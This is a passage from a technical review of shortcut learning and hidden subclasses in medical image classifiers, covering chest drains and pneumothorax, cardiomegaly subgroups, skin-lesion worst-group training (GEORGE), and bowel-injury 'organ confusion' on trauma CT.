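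Label errors complicate the comparison further. The audit found that 90% of the pneumothorax labels were correct overall but only 60% of those on images without a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues repeat these two figures in a way that could pass for the model's own accuracy. If 40% of the "pneumothorax" images without drains show no pneumothorax, and the model scores them like any other negative image, the true AUROC $A$ for real cases satisfies

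$$0.6\,A + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

which gives $A = 0.95$, as high as the AUROC with drains. Wrong test labels could therefore account for the whole gap. This is an extreme case, because the mislabelled patients may well have had other signs that raised their scores. The 60% is also a rough figure. The audit covered 50 pneumothorax images, so if a fifth had no drain, it rests on about ten.

Later studies provide much stronger evidence of the shortcut. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on both collections.

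| Training and test images | Mixed cases | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, tested on NIH (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, tested on CheXpert (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert, tested on NIH (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

A shortage of cases without drains is unlikely to explain the CheXpert gap, because Olesen and colleagues found drains in only about half of the pneumothorax cases they examined there. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the models improved on cases with and without drains, but the gap shrank only from about 10 points to 8.

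Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. They used X-rays on which annotators had outlined the trapped air, so wrong labels are less of a concern, and analyzed the smallest quarter of cases separately. With a simple classifier trained on their existing features, the two best of the eight foundation models detected 97% and 96% of these small pneumothoraces when a chest tube was present. Without a tube, no model did better than guessing. Retraining the full models raised the best result without a tube to 72%.

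Differences in size could hardly explain such a large contrast within the smallest quarter. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* similarly reports that a well-known chest X-ray model performed poorly on tube-free cases of every size. In the data that Li and colleagues used, a tube was present in 74% of the images with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without, so checking only for a tube would give an AUROC of about 0.81.

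Li and colleagues also trained the models to outline the air, which uses a much more detailed label than "yes" and requires more than finding a tube. The tube gave no advantage on this task. For small pneumothoraces, the best model's overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 without a tube and 0.25 with one. The more detailed label seems to have removed the benefit of the shortcut, but the low scores suggest that small pneumothoraces are also hard to see. Outlining and detection are different tasks, so this result does not directly test whether detailed labels improve detection.

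Some developers have trained their systems on more detailed labels. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, built a system that recognises several types of chest tube as well as pneumothorax, and report comparable performance with and without tubes. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, used annotations marked within the images to reduce bias from chest tubes. More recently, *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a commercial-style detector whose developers added hand-annotated X-rays of patients lying down, which helped stop it from mistaking drains for pneumothorax.

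These results suggest that finer labels may help if they expose the shortcut, but they do not isolate the effect of the labels. Graf and colleagues' system also locates the lungs before examining the patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax, which alone could reduce its reliance on tubes.

A shortcut can also look like a difference between patient groups. Earlier researchers had found that pneumothorax models performed differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Labelling patients' sex reveals this gap without showing its cause. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23% of men and 15% of women had a drain, so a model that relies on drains should raise more false alarms in men. When Olesen and colleagues chose test images so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

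### Where clustering works

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' clustering method would have found the drains without an audit. In the pair of clusters it selected, drains appeared in 84% of the low-error images and only 17% of the high-error ones. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where hardware made up 26% of the low-error cluster and 29% of the high-error one, and degenerative disease made up 8% and 12%. Both clusters contained little degenerative disease, the subclass with the worst results, although it accounts for 43% of abnormal cases overall.

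A chest drain is a distinct object that helps predict a collapsed lung, so the model's features are likely to represent it. Mild joint wear is faint and was often labelled normal in the training data, so the features may not separate it from healthy joints. If so, clustering on a model's features is least likely to find the subclasses that the model has failed to learn.

Olesen and colleagues also used their own clustering method to examine predictions of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. In samples from the clusters with the best and worst predictions, they found another visible object, wires from a heart monitor. Among patients without atelectasis, the wires appeared in 95% of the worst-predicted images and 10% of the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst and 99% of the best. A model that treats the wires as a sign of atelectasis would produce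 both patterns.

### Hidden subgroups in heart X-rays

The largest recent test of clustering looked at cardiomegaly, or an enlarged heart. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a binary classifier on an expanded version of CheXpert, which has 223,228 images and detailed patient and imaging records. The model classified 87% of the test images correctly but detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

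They clustered the images using the model's predicted probability of cardiomegaly and features from CLIP, a general model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions. CLIP's features can reflect things that are not needed to detect cardiomegaly, such as the angle of the X-ray. The researchers used a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes data as overlapping clusters, to divide the images into 15 groups. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another. The clustering did not use the correct diagnoses, so a hospital could apply it to new patients. To interpret each group, they compared its recorded attributes with those of all the other images.

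Nobody knows the hidden groups in real data, so Bissoto and colleagues first tested the method on images with two artificial marks, a set of bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared in 80% of images with cardiomegaly and 20% of those without. The presence of each mark therefore multiplies the odds of cardiomegaly by four, and its absence divides them by four. The odds are 16 times higher when both marks are present, 16 times lower when neither is, and unchanged when only one is.

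The marks were unrelated to the diagnosis in the test images, so a model that had learned to rely on them would make most of its mark-related errors on images with both marks or neither. The clustering separated all four combinations and recovered the differences in accuracy between them. Comparing images by only one mark missed much of the gap, because it mixed images with strong misleading evidence and images where the marks cancelled out. The test shows that the method can find something like a chest drain, but because the marks were deliberately conspicuous, it provides little evidence about whether the method can find faint fractures or mild joint wear.

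On the real images, the discovered groups differed far more than the demographic ones.

| Grouping | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Race (White, Black or Asian) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Age (up to 60 or over 60) | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| All recorded attributes, including other diseases and type of view | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Discovered groups | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Discovered groups without the worst one | 0.76 | 0.92 |

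The worst group accounts for much of this contrast. The model gave almost every image in it a positive result, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients. About 61% of the group had cardiomegaly, which is why the accuracy was 0.61. As in the same team's 2025 study, the clustering had used the model's predictions and put many of its positive results in one group. Without this group, the discovered groups span 16 points, only slightly more than the 14 points for the recorded attributes.

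Bissoto and colleagues correctly argue that differences in how common cardiomegaly is cannot explain the gaps, because sensitivity also varied, from 0.10 to 0.98, and AUROC from 0.67 to 0.89. However, grouping images by the model's predictions affects these measures too. A group of images with low scores will have low sensitivity. Similar scores within a group also tend to lower its AUROC, because the model distinguishes less between the images. Comparing the discovered groups with groups based on CLIP's features alone would show how much of the gap this effect produces.

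### Coarse labels or image acquisition

The cardiomegaly gaps seem to have more to do with how hospitals took the images than with a coarse label. Of the recorded attributes, the view (frontal or lateral) and the beam direction were most strongly linked to the discovered groups. The heart looks larger when the beam enters through the front of the chest (AP) than when it enters through the back (PA). The model detected 46% of enlarged hearts on AP images, with an AUROC of 0.85, and 59% on PA images, with an AUROC of 0.90.

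A finer diagnostic label would not undo this magnification. The model might do better if it were given the beam direction as an input, and some patients may need a second image. Hospitals also tend to use the less reliable view for patients too ill to stand, so these images may be harder to interpret for other reasons.

Not every group fits this explanation. One of the worst-performing groups, with an accuracy of 0.76, contained many images showing pacemakers, which suggests another shortcut. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70% to 73%, although only 200 test images had been checked for pacemakers. Several groups had no clear link to any recorded attribute, and Bissoto and colleagues do not claim to have identified causes. The groups also depended on the features used to form them. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version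 trained on biomedical images, the gaps stayed similar in size, but more of the groups were associated with lung disease.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* provides separate evidence that image acquisition matters. The researchers grouped X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contained, which depends on things like sharpness and noise, without using diagnoses or patient records. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and shares of positive cases, sometimes nearly twice as much. The main comparison pooled images from four collections, but the models had trained on only one, so the groups may partly reflect differences between hospitals, which would still not come from the diagnostic label.

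The attribute that matters most also varies between types of image. *Beyond Metadata* describes CAPRA, a method that estimates attributes such as age and image quality from the image when records are missing. The largest gap was between age groups in eye photographs (18 points) and between parts of the body in skin images (50 points). A standard list of extra labels is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of scan. CAPRA needs a small set of images with recorded attributes to check its estimates, so it cannot find a subclass that nobody has thought to record.

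## Two kinds of benign skin lesion under one label

Some harmless moles look so much like cancer that a doctor has to send a tissue sample to a pathologist to rule it out, while others are plainly harmless. Both kinds are labeled "benign" in the public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which many researchers use to train skin cancer classifiers. Sohoni and colleagues measured how well a classifier trained on the labels "benign" and "malignant" handled each kind. They then went further than the X-ray audits by retraining the classifier with a method they call GEORGE to try to improve its worst results.

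### Easy and hard benign images

About 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch used to calibrate colour. Of the benign lesions without a patch, 49% had needed a biopsy. The classifier's AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 on images without a patch and 0.875 on the biopsied benign lesions. Each AUROC is calculated from a set of benign images and all the malignant ones, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the benign subclasses, and we can use it to work out the missing ones.

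| Benign images | Approximate share | AUROC against all malignant images |
|---|---|---|
| With a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 (calculated) |
| No patch, no biopsy | 27% | 0.97 (calculated) |
| No patch, biopsy | 25% | 0.875 |
| All benign images | 100% | 0.957 |

The patch images all come from SONIC, a study of moles in children, so they could be easy to classify because of the patch, the moles, or anything else that sets the collection apart.

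In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier would use the patch as a shortcut. In their download of the archive, 46% of benign images had a patch and no malignant image did. They trained a standard network on these images, then pasted patches beside 361 malignant lesions. The network's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, which shows that it had learned to associate the patch with benign lesions.

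They also did the reverse, replacing the patches in benign images with artificial skin. Specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788, but it was only 0.537 on benign images that never had a patch. The patch images were still much easier to classify with the patch gone, so Nauta and colleagues suspected that patches occur more often beside lesions that are clearly benign.

### One threshold for easy and hard lesions

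Sohoni and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen from the overall results would give a much lower sensitivity than intended on the biopsied subclass. Their figures don't show this directly, because sensitivity is the share of cancers that a model catches and the biopsied subclass contains only benign lesions. Every row of the table uses the same malignant images, so a given threshold catches the same cancers in each row and only the false alarms differ.

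Raising the threshold to limit those false alarms would make the model miss more cancers. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the AUROCs. A threshold that catches 90% of cancers would flag about 12% of all benign images, but about 36% of the biopsied ones. A clinic that sees mostly suspicious lesions would get about three times as many false alarms as it expected. If it raised the threshold to bring the rate back to 12%, the model would catch only about 68% of cancers.

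Some cancers are harder to classify than others, too. Ambiguous ones probably get lower scores than obvious ones, so a threshold that catches 90% of all cancers would catch less than 90% of the ambiguous ones. Sohoni and colleagues may have had this in mind, but checking it would require dividing the malignant images into subclasses as well.

### How GEORGE works

GEORGE tries to improve the worst subclass without anyone having to label the subclasses. It has three steps:

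1. Train an ordinary classifier on the coarse labels.
2. Take the features that the network computes just before its final decision, and cluster the images of each class separately. Each cluster serves as a guess at a subclass.
3. Train a new classifier on the same coarse labels, but minimise the loss on the worst cluster instead of the average loss.

For the skin images, Sohoni and colleagues compressed the features to two dimensions before clustering them. They tried two to ten clusters per class and kept the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer points are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and a small group may be the rare subclass that the model gets wrong. To find these groups, they split each cluster into five and kept the pieces that were more distinct than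 the original cluster and not too small.

The third step uses group distributionally robust optimisation, the worst-group training described in the first section. If $z_i$ is the subclass of example $i$, $n_c$ is the number of examples in subclass $c$, and $\ell$ is the loss, the aim is to find the classifier $f$ that achieves

$$\min_f \; \max_c \; \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i:\, z_i = c} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

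The label $y_i$ is still only "benign" or "malignant". GEORGE replaces the unknown $z_i$ with the image's cluster. Dividing by $n_c$ gives a subclass of 50 images the same weight as one of 5,000, and taking the maximum makes the objective depend only on the subclass whose average loss is currently highest.

Sohoni and colleagues had to adapt this method for the skin data. Malignant images are much rarer than benign ones, so an ordinary classifier does far worse on the malignant images, and the worst group would usually have been the cancers. They therefore paired each benign cluster with all the malignant images and minimised the loss on the pairing where it was highest.

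### A rare subclass that standard training gives up on

The theoretical case for worst-group training is the example with two measurements from the first section. Each case has two hidden attributes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are either +1 or −1. The label is $z_2$ alone. Apart from a little noise, the two measurements are

$$v_1 = 4z_1, \qquad v_2 = z_1 + 3z_2$$

The attributes agree in most cases and disagree in a small share $\alpha$ of each class. The first measurement is then a shortcut, because it does not measure $z_2$ directly but predicts the label correctly whenever the attributes agree. It predicts the wrong label on the rare subclass where they disagree. Sohoni and colleagues prove that, for small $\alpha$, standard training's accuracy on this subclass is at most a constant times $\alpha$, while worst-group training's accuracy approaches 100%.

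How rare the subclass must be for the model to fail on it depends on how tightly training restricts the model's weights. With a weight vector of length one, standard training puts the centre of the rare subclass on the wrong side of the boundary once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.4%. If the length can be two, the threshold falls to about 0.002%, because the common cases are then classified so safely that the rare ones have more influence on the boundary. The proof shows that coarse labels and rarity can together cause complete failure on one subclass, but not that a real network will fail on a subclass that makes up 1% of its class.

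The biopsied lesions make up about a quarter of the benign images, so they are not rare in this sense.

### Better on birds but not on skin

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on three benchmarks as well as the skin images. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of each kind appear against the matching background. A standard network tends to use the background, and its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 63.3%. GEORGE raised this to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and blond men were rare, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 40.3% to 53.7%. Worst-group training with the true subclass labels reached 89.3%, so these clusters were a poor substitute for real labels. Clustering features from a network pretrained on a huge image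 collection raised GEORGE's accuracy to 87.3%.

On the skin images, neither version of worst-group training helped.

| AUROC (95% interval) | Standard training | GEORGE | True subclass labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.957 ± 0.002 | 0.927 ± 0.008 | 0.933 ± 0.005 |
| No patch | 0.922 ± 0.003 | 0.912 ± 0.005 | 0.923 ± 0.003 |
| No patch, biopsy | 0.875 ± 0.005 | 0.876 ± 0.006 | 0.875 ± 0.004 |

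Overall performance fell. By the same arithmetic as before, nearly all of that drop must come from the patch images, whose AUROC fell from about 0.99 to about 0.94. Worst-group training does little to maintain a wide margin on an easy group. Here that margin shrank, and performance on the hard lesions did not improve.

The last column is weaker evidence than its heading suggests. The "true" labels used in training recorded only whether there was a patch, not whether the lesion was biopsied, so we can't tell from the 0.875 what would happen if training gave extra weight to the biopsied lesions. GEORGE, which scored 0.876, comes closer to that test because its clustering separated out most of the biopsied lesions in 70% of runs.

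GEORGE did help on the skin images in one experiment, in which Sohoni and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of them. When they changed the method slightly to discard small clusters, AUROC on the worst subclass was 4 points higher than with standard training. Mislabelled images probably end up in small clusters of their own, so discarding those clusters would remove them from the training data. The change therefore addresses wrong labels more than coarse ones.

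### Subclasses inside a network trained on two labels

The clustering results are some of the best evidence that a network trained on coarse labels can learn distinctions that the labels leave out. The labels didn't include patches or biopsies, yet patch and no-patch images fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time. In the 70% of runs that separated out the biopsied lesions, at least 77% of the images in one cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. In an experiment where the network only had to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, 60% of runs put sevens written in a different style into their own cluster.

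This makes the simplest form of the unlearned-features explanation less likely, at least for skin lesions. The network may still lack the features that separate cancers from benign lesions that are hard to classify.

Some of the separation may also follow automatically from the performance gap. Suppose a class has two equally large subclasses, and a model gets 90% of one right and 60% of the other. Collecting its errors gives a group in which 80% of the images come from the second subclass. On Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, Sohoni and colleagues used only slightly more information than this, clustering images by their distance from the decision boundary. The clusters were far from pure. The one that best matched water birds on land contained 91% of those images, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. GEORGE still improved the worst result using these clusters.

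The clusters are useful for measuring performance even where retraining fails. The overall AUROC on skin images was 0.957, but on the worst cluster it was 0.893, much closer to the 0.875 on the biopsied subclass. A hospital could have used the clusters to detect the model's problem without knowing which patients had a biopsy.

### Inherently hard, or hard for this network?

Sohoni and colleagues suggest that the biopsied and no-patch images are inherently hard, which is a reasonable guess. Doctors biopsy a lesion when they cannot settle the diagnosis by looking, so the biopsied group is selected for difficulty, much like the "subtle" fractures in the hip X-rays. Training with the patch labels also failed to significantly reduce the loss on no-patch images in the *training* set, even though that was the explicit goal. If the only problem had been that these images had too little weight, increasing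 their weight should have reduced their training loss at least somewhat.

The patch shortcut does not seem to limit performance on images without patches. Nauta and colleagues replaced every patch in the training data with artificial skin and retrained their network. Specificity on these images rose from 0.537 to 0.586, but sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.868, which looks more like a shift in the decision threshold than an improvement.

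*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) provides similar evidence from newer ISIC data. It compared five ways of estimating a classifier's uncertainty about each image. The methods largely agreed on which images were hard, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.91. The best predictor of uncertainty was how doctors had confirmed the diagnosis, and uncertainty was higher for images of biopsied lesions. All five methods also gave higher uncertainty for 3,289 lesions that the archive lists as indeterminate, which the researchers had kept out of training.

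All five methods used the same network design and training images, so they could agree because of a shared weakness that a different network would not have. The way doctors confirmed the diagnosis also had only a small effect in two of the most accurate methods and its largest effect in the least accurate one.

If some lesions are too ambiguous in a photograph, it makes sense to refer them to a doctor. With the method that did this best, referring the 20% of images with the highest uncertainty cut the error rate on the rest from 7.4% to 2.5%. Referral would still miss some mistakes, because the classifiers tended to be confident on images that nearly all the methods got wrong. Koole and colleagues also noticed that the images most confidently classified as non-malignant almost all contained a measurement marker, which a doctor adds when a lesion seems worth measuring. They did not measure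 this effect, but the marker looks like another shortcut, and relying on it would be dangerous.

The difficulty could still be particular to this network. Sohoni and colleagues tried one network design, trained for 20 passes through the data, and acknowledge that its capacity may have been the limit. Changing the weight of the examples did not help this network, but the experiment does not show whether different labels would have.

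### Weighting subclasses and predicting them

There are two quite different ways to use a subclass label in training. GEORGE uses it to decide how much each example counts. The 26-label seizure detector at Stanford used its labels as outputs that the network had to predict. The difference is easy to see in the loss. If each subclass $z$ belongs to one class $y$, and a network outputs a probability for every subclass, its loss on one example splits into two parts:

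$$-\log p(z \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(z \mid y, x)$$

The first part is the ordinary coarse loss, and the second is the penalty for confusing subclasses within the same class, such as two kinds of harmless mole. Worst-group training keeps only the first part and multiplies it by a weight that depends on $z$. This can give a subclass more influence on training, but it never rewards the network for recognising that subclass. Training the network to predict the subclass adds the second part, which can lead the network to learn new features. Those features improve the cancer decision only if they also reduce the first part.

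GEORGE never trains the network to predict a clinical state, so the negative result on skin does not test the hypothesis that Saab and colleagues proposed for seizures. "Biopsied" would not be a very good label to predict anyway, because it records a doctor's doubt. A diagnosis such as "seborrhoeic keratosis" (a common harmless growth) has a typical appearance that a network could learn.

For the coloured patch, neither use of the label would be enough. Worst-group training works on Waterbirds because the data include some water birds on land, and giving them more weight breaks the link between bird and background. The ISIC data contain no malignant image with a patch to give more weight to. Asking the network to predict "benign with patch" as a separate class could even make things worse, because every patched image in training would belong to that class, and the network would probably put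 a cancer photographed beside a patch there too. The training data have to change. Nauta and colleagues retrained their network without patches, and its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches beside cancers. This drop is large, but much smaller than before retraining.

### Training on 757 diseases

*Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) used detailed diagnoses as outputs. Its dataset contained 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases, which dermatologists had arranged in a tree with three top-level branches: benign lesions, malignant lesions and conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation.

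Many of the diseases had too few images to learn from, so they used a simple rule to choose the training classes. Starting from the top of the tree, a branch becomes a single class if it contains fewer than 1,000 images. Otherwise the rule moves down and checks each of its sub-branches. This produced 757 classes, including several types of melanoma. To get the probability of a broader category, they added up the probabilities of the classes below it:

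$$P(\text{malignant}) = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{malignant classes}} P(v)$$

For comparison, they also trained a network directly on the broad categories. The table shows accuracy averaged over the categories, with the standard deviation across nine splits of the data.

| Task | Trained on the broad categories | Trained on 757 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 69.4 ± 0.8% | 72.1 ± 0.9% |
| Nine categories | 48.9 ± 1.9% | 55.4 ± 1.7% |

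Finer labels reduced errors by about 9% on the three-category task and 13% on the nine-category task. Unlike the changes in GEORGE, this is a clear gain on skin images, and it came from training the network to predict the finer labels. This suggests that the coarse label made the network somewhat less accurate.

The study by Esteva and colleagues doesn't settle how much the coarse label matters for detecting cancer. Its tasks had three and nine categories, rather than just benign and malignant. The gain from fine training was smaller with three categories than with nine, so it might be smaller still with two. Dermatologists had labelled these images, often without a biopsy, so part of the gain could be better agreement with dermatologists' habits. The study also compares coarse and fine training only by average accuracy. If the improvement came mostly from lesions that were already fairly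 easy, the gap between easy and hard benign lesions could have stayed the same or grown. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as a case where detailed labels were crucial, although such labels did not always improve coarse decisions in its own experiments.

The main tests in the 2017 study were binary and used only lesions with a biopsy result. One compared common skin cancers with seborrhoeic keratoses, and two compared melanomas with harmless moles. The 757-class network's AUROC was above 0.91 on each test, and it did better than most of the 21 or more dermatologists who looked at the same images. None of these tests included a network trained on coarse labels.

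These results also bear on whether biopsied lesions are inherently hard to classify. Experts who had only the image made many mistakes. In the nine-category task, the network and two dermatologists all often confused melanomas with benign moles, as we would expect if the images lack some of the necessary information. But an AUROC above 0.91 on biopsied lesions is higher than the 0.875 that Sohoni and colleagues found, so their figure may not be the limit. We shouldn't credit the whole difference to finer labels, because the two studies used different test images and Esteva and colleagues had more than five times as many training images.

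### Recent work on binary and multiclass training

Direct tests of whether detailed diagnoses improve a benign-or-malignant decision are still hard to find in the skin literature of 2025 and 2026. The closest study, *Hierarchical Deep Learning Framework for Skin Disease and Cancer Classification Performance Enhancement* (Chaitan, Tengjongdee and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the benign-or-malignant decision as a step towards identifying six skin conditions. It compares single six-class networks with a chain of binary networks that first separates benign from malignant, then narrows down the condition within each group. The chain's average recall was 82.6%, compared with 60.3% for the best single network.

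This does not clearly favour binary labels, because the chain used the detailed diagnoses too, in its later steps. It also had an advantage because Chaitan and colleagues could pick the best of four network designs at every step, while the six-class approach had to use one design for everything. The relevant comparison would be between the chain's first step and a six-class network whose outputs are added up into benign and malignant, as in the 2017 study.

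Their grouping also shows how a binary label can hide a clinical decision. They had three benign and three malignant conditions. Actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, must have counted as benign, because the other candidates for the malignant group are all cancers. Esteva and colleagues grouped it with malignant lesions because it can turn into cancer. Two classifiers trained on these different groupings may therefore label the same patch differently, even if both have learned their training labels perfectly.

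Several developers have chosen more detailed targets without testing how much they help. Hasan and Rifat (2025), in *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection*, built a system to separate malignant from benign lesions and sorted their additional training images into three classes by diagnosis. Koole and colleagues trained one network to make both a binary and a five-class decision, but did not train a binary version for comparison. In *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (2020), the winners of a 2020 melanoma competition listed a "good choice of model target" among their four keys to success.

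Other kinds of cancer imaging offer a more direct test. *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026) compares networks that only detect malignant lesions in mammograms and CT scans with networks that also predict features such as a lesion's shape, margin or texture. The extra predictions generally improved cancer detection, but on mammograms, predicting the shape of a mass did not help some networks, and poor shape prediction was not the reason. Radiologists use shape to judge whether a mass is cancerous, so even a clinically relevant label may add little if the network has already learned enough from the coarse label.

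## Bowel injury confused with other injuries on trauma CT

The hardest negatives in the skin data were harmless lesions that resembled cancer. After a car crash, a patient who counts as negative can have a different serious injury. Raythatha and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that look for bowel injuries on CT, a scan that uses X-rays to build a three-dimensional picture of the body. Bowel injury is rare and has a high death rate, especially when doctors find it late. *Dual-Energy CT in the Acute Setting* describes the signs of bowel injury as subtle or indirect, and notes that patients often have several other injuries that distract the person reading the scan.

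The scans come from a public collection that Rudie, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe in *The RSNA Abdominal Traumatic Injury CT (RATIC) Dataset*. Of the 3,147 patients in its training set, 71 (2.3%) had an injury to the bowel or the mesentery, the tissue that holds the bowel in place and carries its blood supply. The other 3,076 all count as "no bowel injury", but 839 of them had another recorded injury, such as a torn liver or spleen.

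Raythatha and colleagues measured specificity (one minus the false positive rate) separately in 50 patients with no abdominal pathology and in 58 with an injured liver, spleen or kidney but no bowel injury.

### Five models, two kinds of negative

Two of the five models, MedCLIP and RadDINO, are general-purpose foundation models. Raythatha and colleagues used MedCLIP "zero-shot", without any training on the new task. It compares an image with written descriptions of each possible answer and picks the closest match. For RadDINO, they kept the model fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the model's features. The other three models were trained on labelled trauma scans. They are a convolutional network (CNN), a Transformer, and the ensemble of networks that won a 2023 competition on this collection.

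| Model | Specificity, no abdominal pathology (n=50) | Specificity, other organ injured (n=58) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, zero-shot | 84% | 32.8% | 51 |
| RadDINO, linear probe | 100% | 50.0% | 50 |
| CNN | 96% | 55.2% | 41 |
| Transformer | 100% | 75.9% | 24 |
| Competition-winning ensemble | 100% | 87.9% | 12 |

Every model raised more false alarms on patients with another injury than on patients without one. Neither group had bowel injuries, so a difference in prevalence between them can't explain this. Bowel injury was far more common in Raythatha and colleagues' test set than in the training data, where 2.3% of patients had one, and a threshold that suits one setting can be badly wrong in the other. But each model used the same threshold for both groups, so its scores must have been higher for patients with other injuries. The models detect that something is wrong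 in the abdomen more readily than they identify what it is, which Raythatha and colleagues call "organ confusion".

### Confusion without a coarse label

MedCLIP had the largest drop, and a coarse "no bowel injury" label cannot have caused it, because MedCLIP never trained on that label. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it on chest X-rays and radiology reports, using 14 types of finding to decide which images and sentences belonged together. It can sometimes recognize a new disease. Although it had seen no COVID-19 images in training, prompts describing what the disease looks like let it separate COVID-19 from other cases with over 80% accuracy. But those images were still chest X-rays, and nothing in its training would reward it for telling a torn bowel from a bleeding liver.

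We could call that underspecification too, since the 14 findings leave out everything below the chest. But in *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained RadDINO on 838,000 chest X-rays without labels or reports. Only the linear probe on top of it learned from the trauma labels. RadDINO's drop was almost the same, which makes underspecification less convincing as a full explanation. A simpler explanation for both models is that they had learned from the wrong part of the body and the wrong kind of scan.

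### Different thresholds

The three models that trained fully on trauma scans had smaller drops, and Raythatha and colleagues suggest that labelled training reduces the confusion. They acknowledge that this comparison is observational, because the models also differ in design. The very different thresholds the models used are a bigger problem, because a model that never flagged an injury would have no drop. The ensemble, which had the best specificity, detected only 40.5% of bowel injuries, while the two foundation models detected 79% and 91%.

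We can estimate the ensemble's specificity at a lower threshold if we assume that the scores of patients with and without a bowel injury follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that detects 79% of bowel injuries, the ensemble's AUROC of 0.64 on the 100-patient test set implies a specificity of about 38% in patients with other injuries. Its reported sensitivity and specificity imply about 55%. The foundation models had specificities of 33% and 50%, so most of the ensemble's advantage, and perhaps all of it, could come from its stricter threshold.

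All the models did poorly on this task, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, not far above chance. The test set apparently contained 42 patients with bowel injuries, with the 58 organ-injury patients as the only negatives, since a sensitivity of 40.5% fits 17 out of 42. With so few patients, an AUROC of 0.64 has a margin of error of about ±0.11. Raythatha and colleagues describe the foundation models' discrimination as equivalent to that of the other models, but the test could easily have missed a real difference.

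The small groups make the ranking of the models less certain than the main result. MedCLIP's 51-point drop has a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 67 points. Even the ensemble's drop, with false alarms rising from none in 50 patients to seven in 58, would be unlikely by chance. But the CNN and RadDINO, for example, differ by only three patients in the organ-injury group.

### Familiar patients and different hospitals

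The 50 patients with no abdominal pathology came from the training data, so four of the five models had probably learned that these patients had no bowel injury. This inflates the results in the first column of the table and exaggerates the drops. The ensemble is especially likely to have benefited, because the winning team trained some of its networks on the full training set, as Nischaydnk explains in *RSNA-2023-1st-place-solution*. RadDINO's linear probe has far fewer adjustable weights, so it is less able to memorise patients. MedCLIP's drop is the most trustworthy because it had never seen any of these patients.

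The groups may also differ in ways that have little to do with organs. Rudie and colleagues report that 17 of the 203 patients from one hospital had a bowel injury, compared with one of 307 from another. Some hospitals chose the type of scan based on the severity of the trauma. A model could therefore learn to associate a type of scan with serious injury, and raise false alarms on patients with a torn spleen without confusing the spleen with the bowel. Such shortcuts can account for much of a model's apparent performance. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) cites a hip-fracture classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 once researchers matched patients on personal and hospital characteristics.

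Wrong labels are a weaker explanation. Volunteer radiologists checked for bowel injury only on scans that the contributing hospital had already flagged for it. If a hospital noticed a liver injury but missed a bowel injury, the patient would be labeled "no bowel injury", and flagging that patient would be correct. But RadDINO flagged 29 of the 58 patients, and hospitals are unlikely to have missed a bowel injury in close to half of them.

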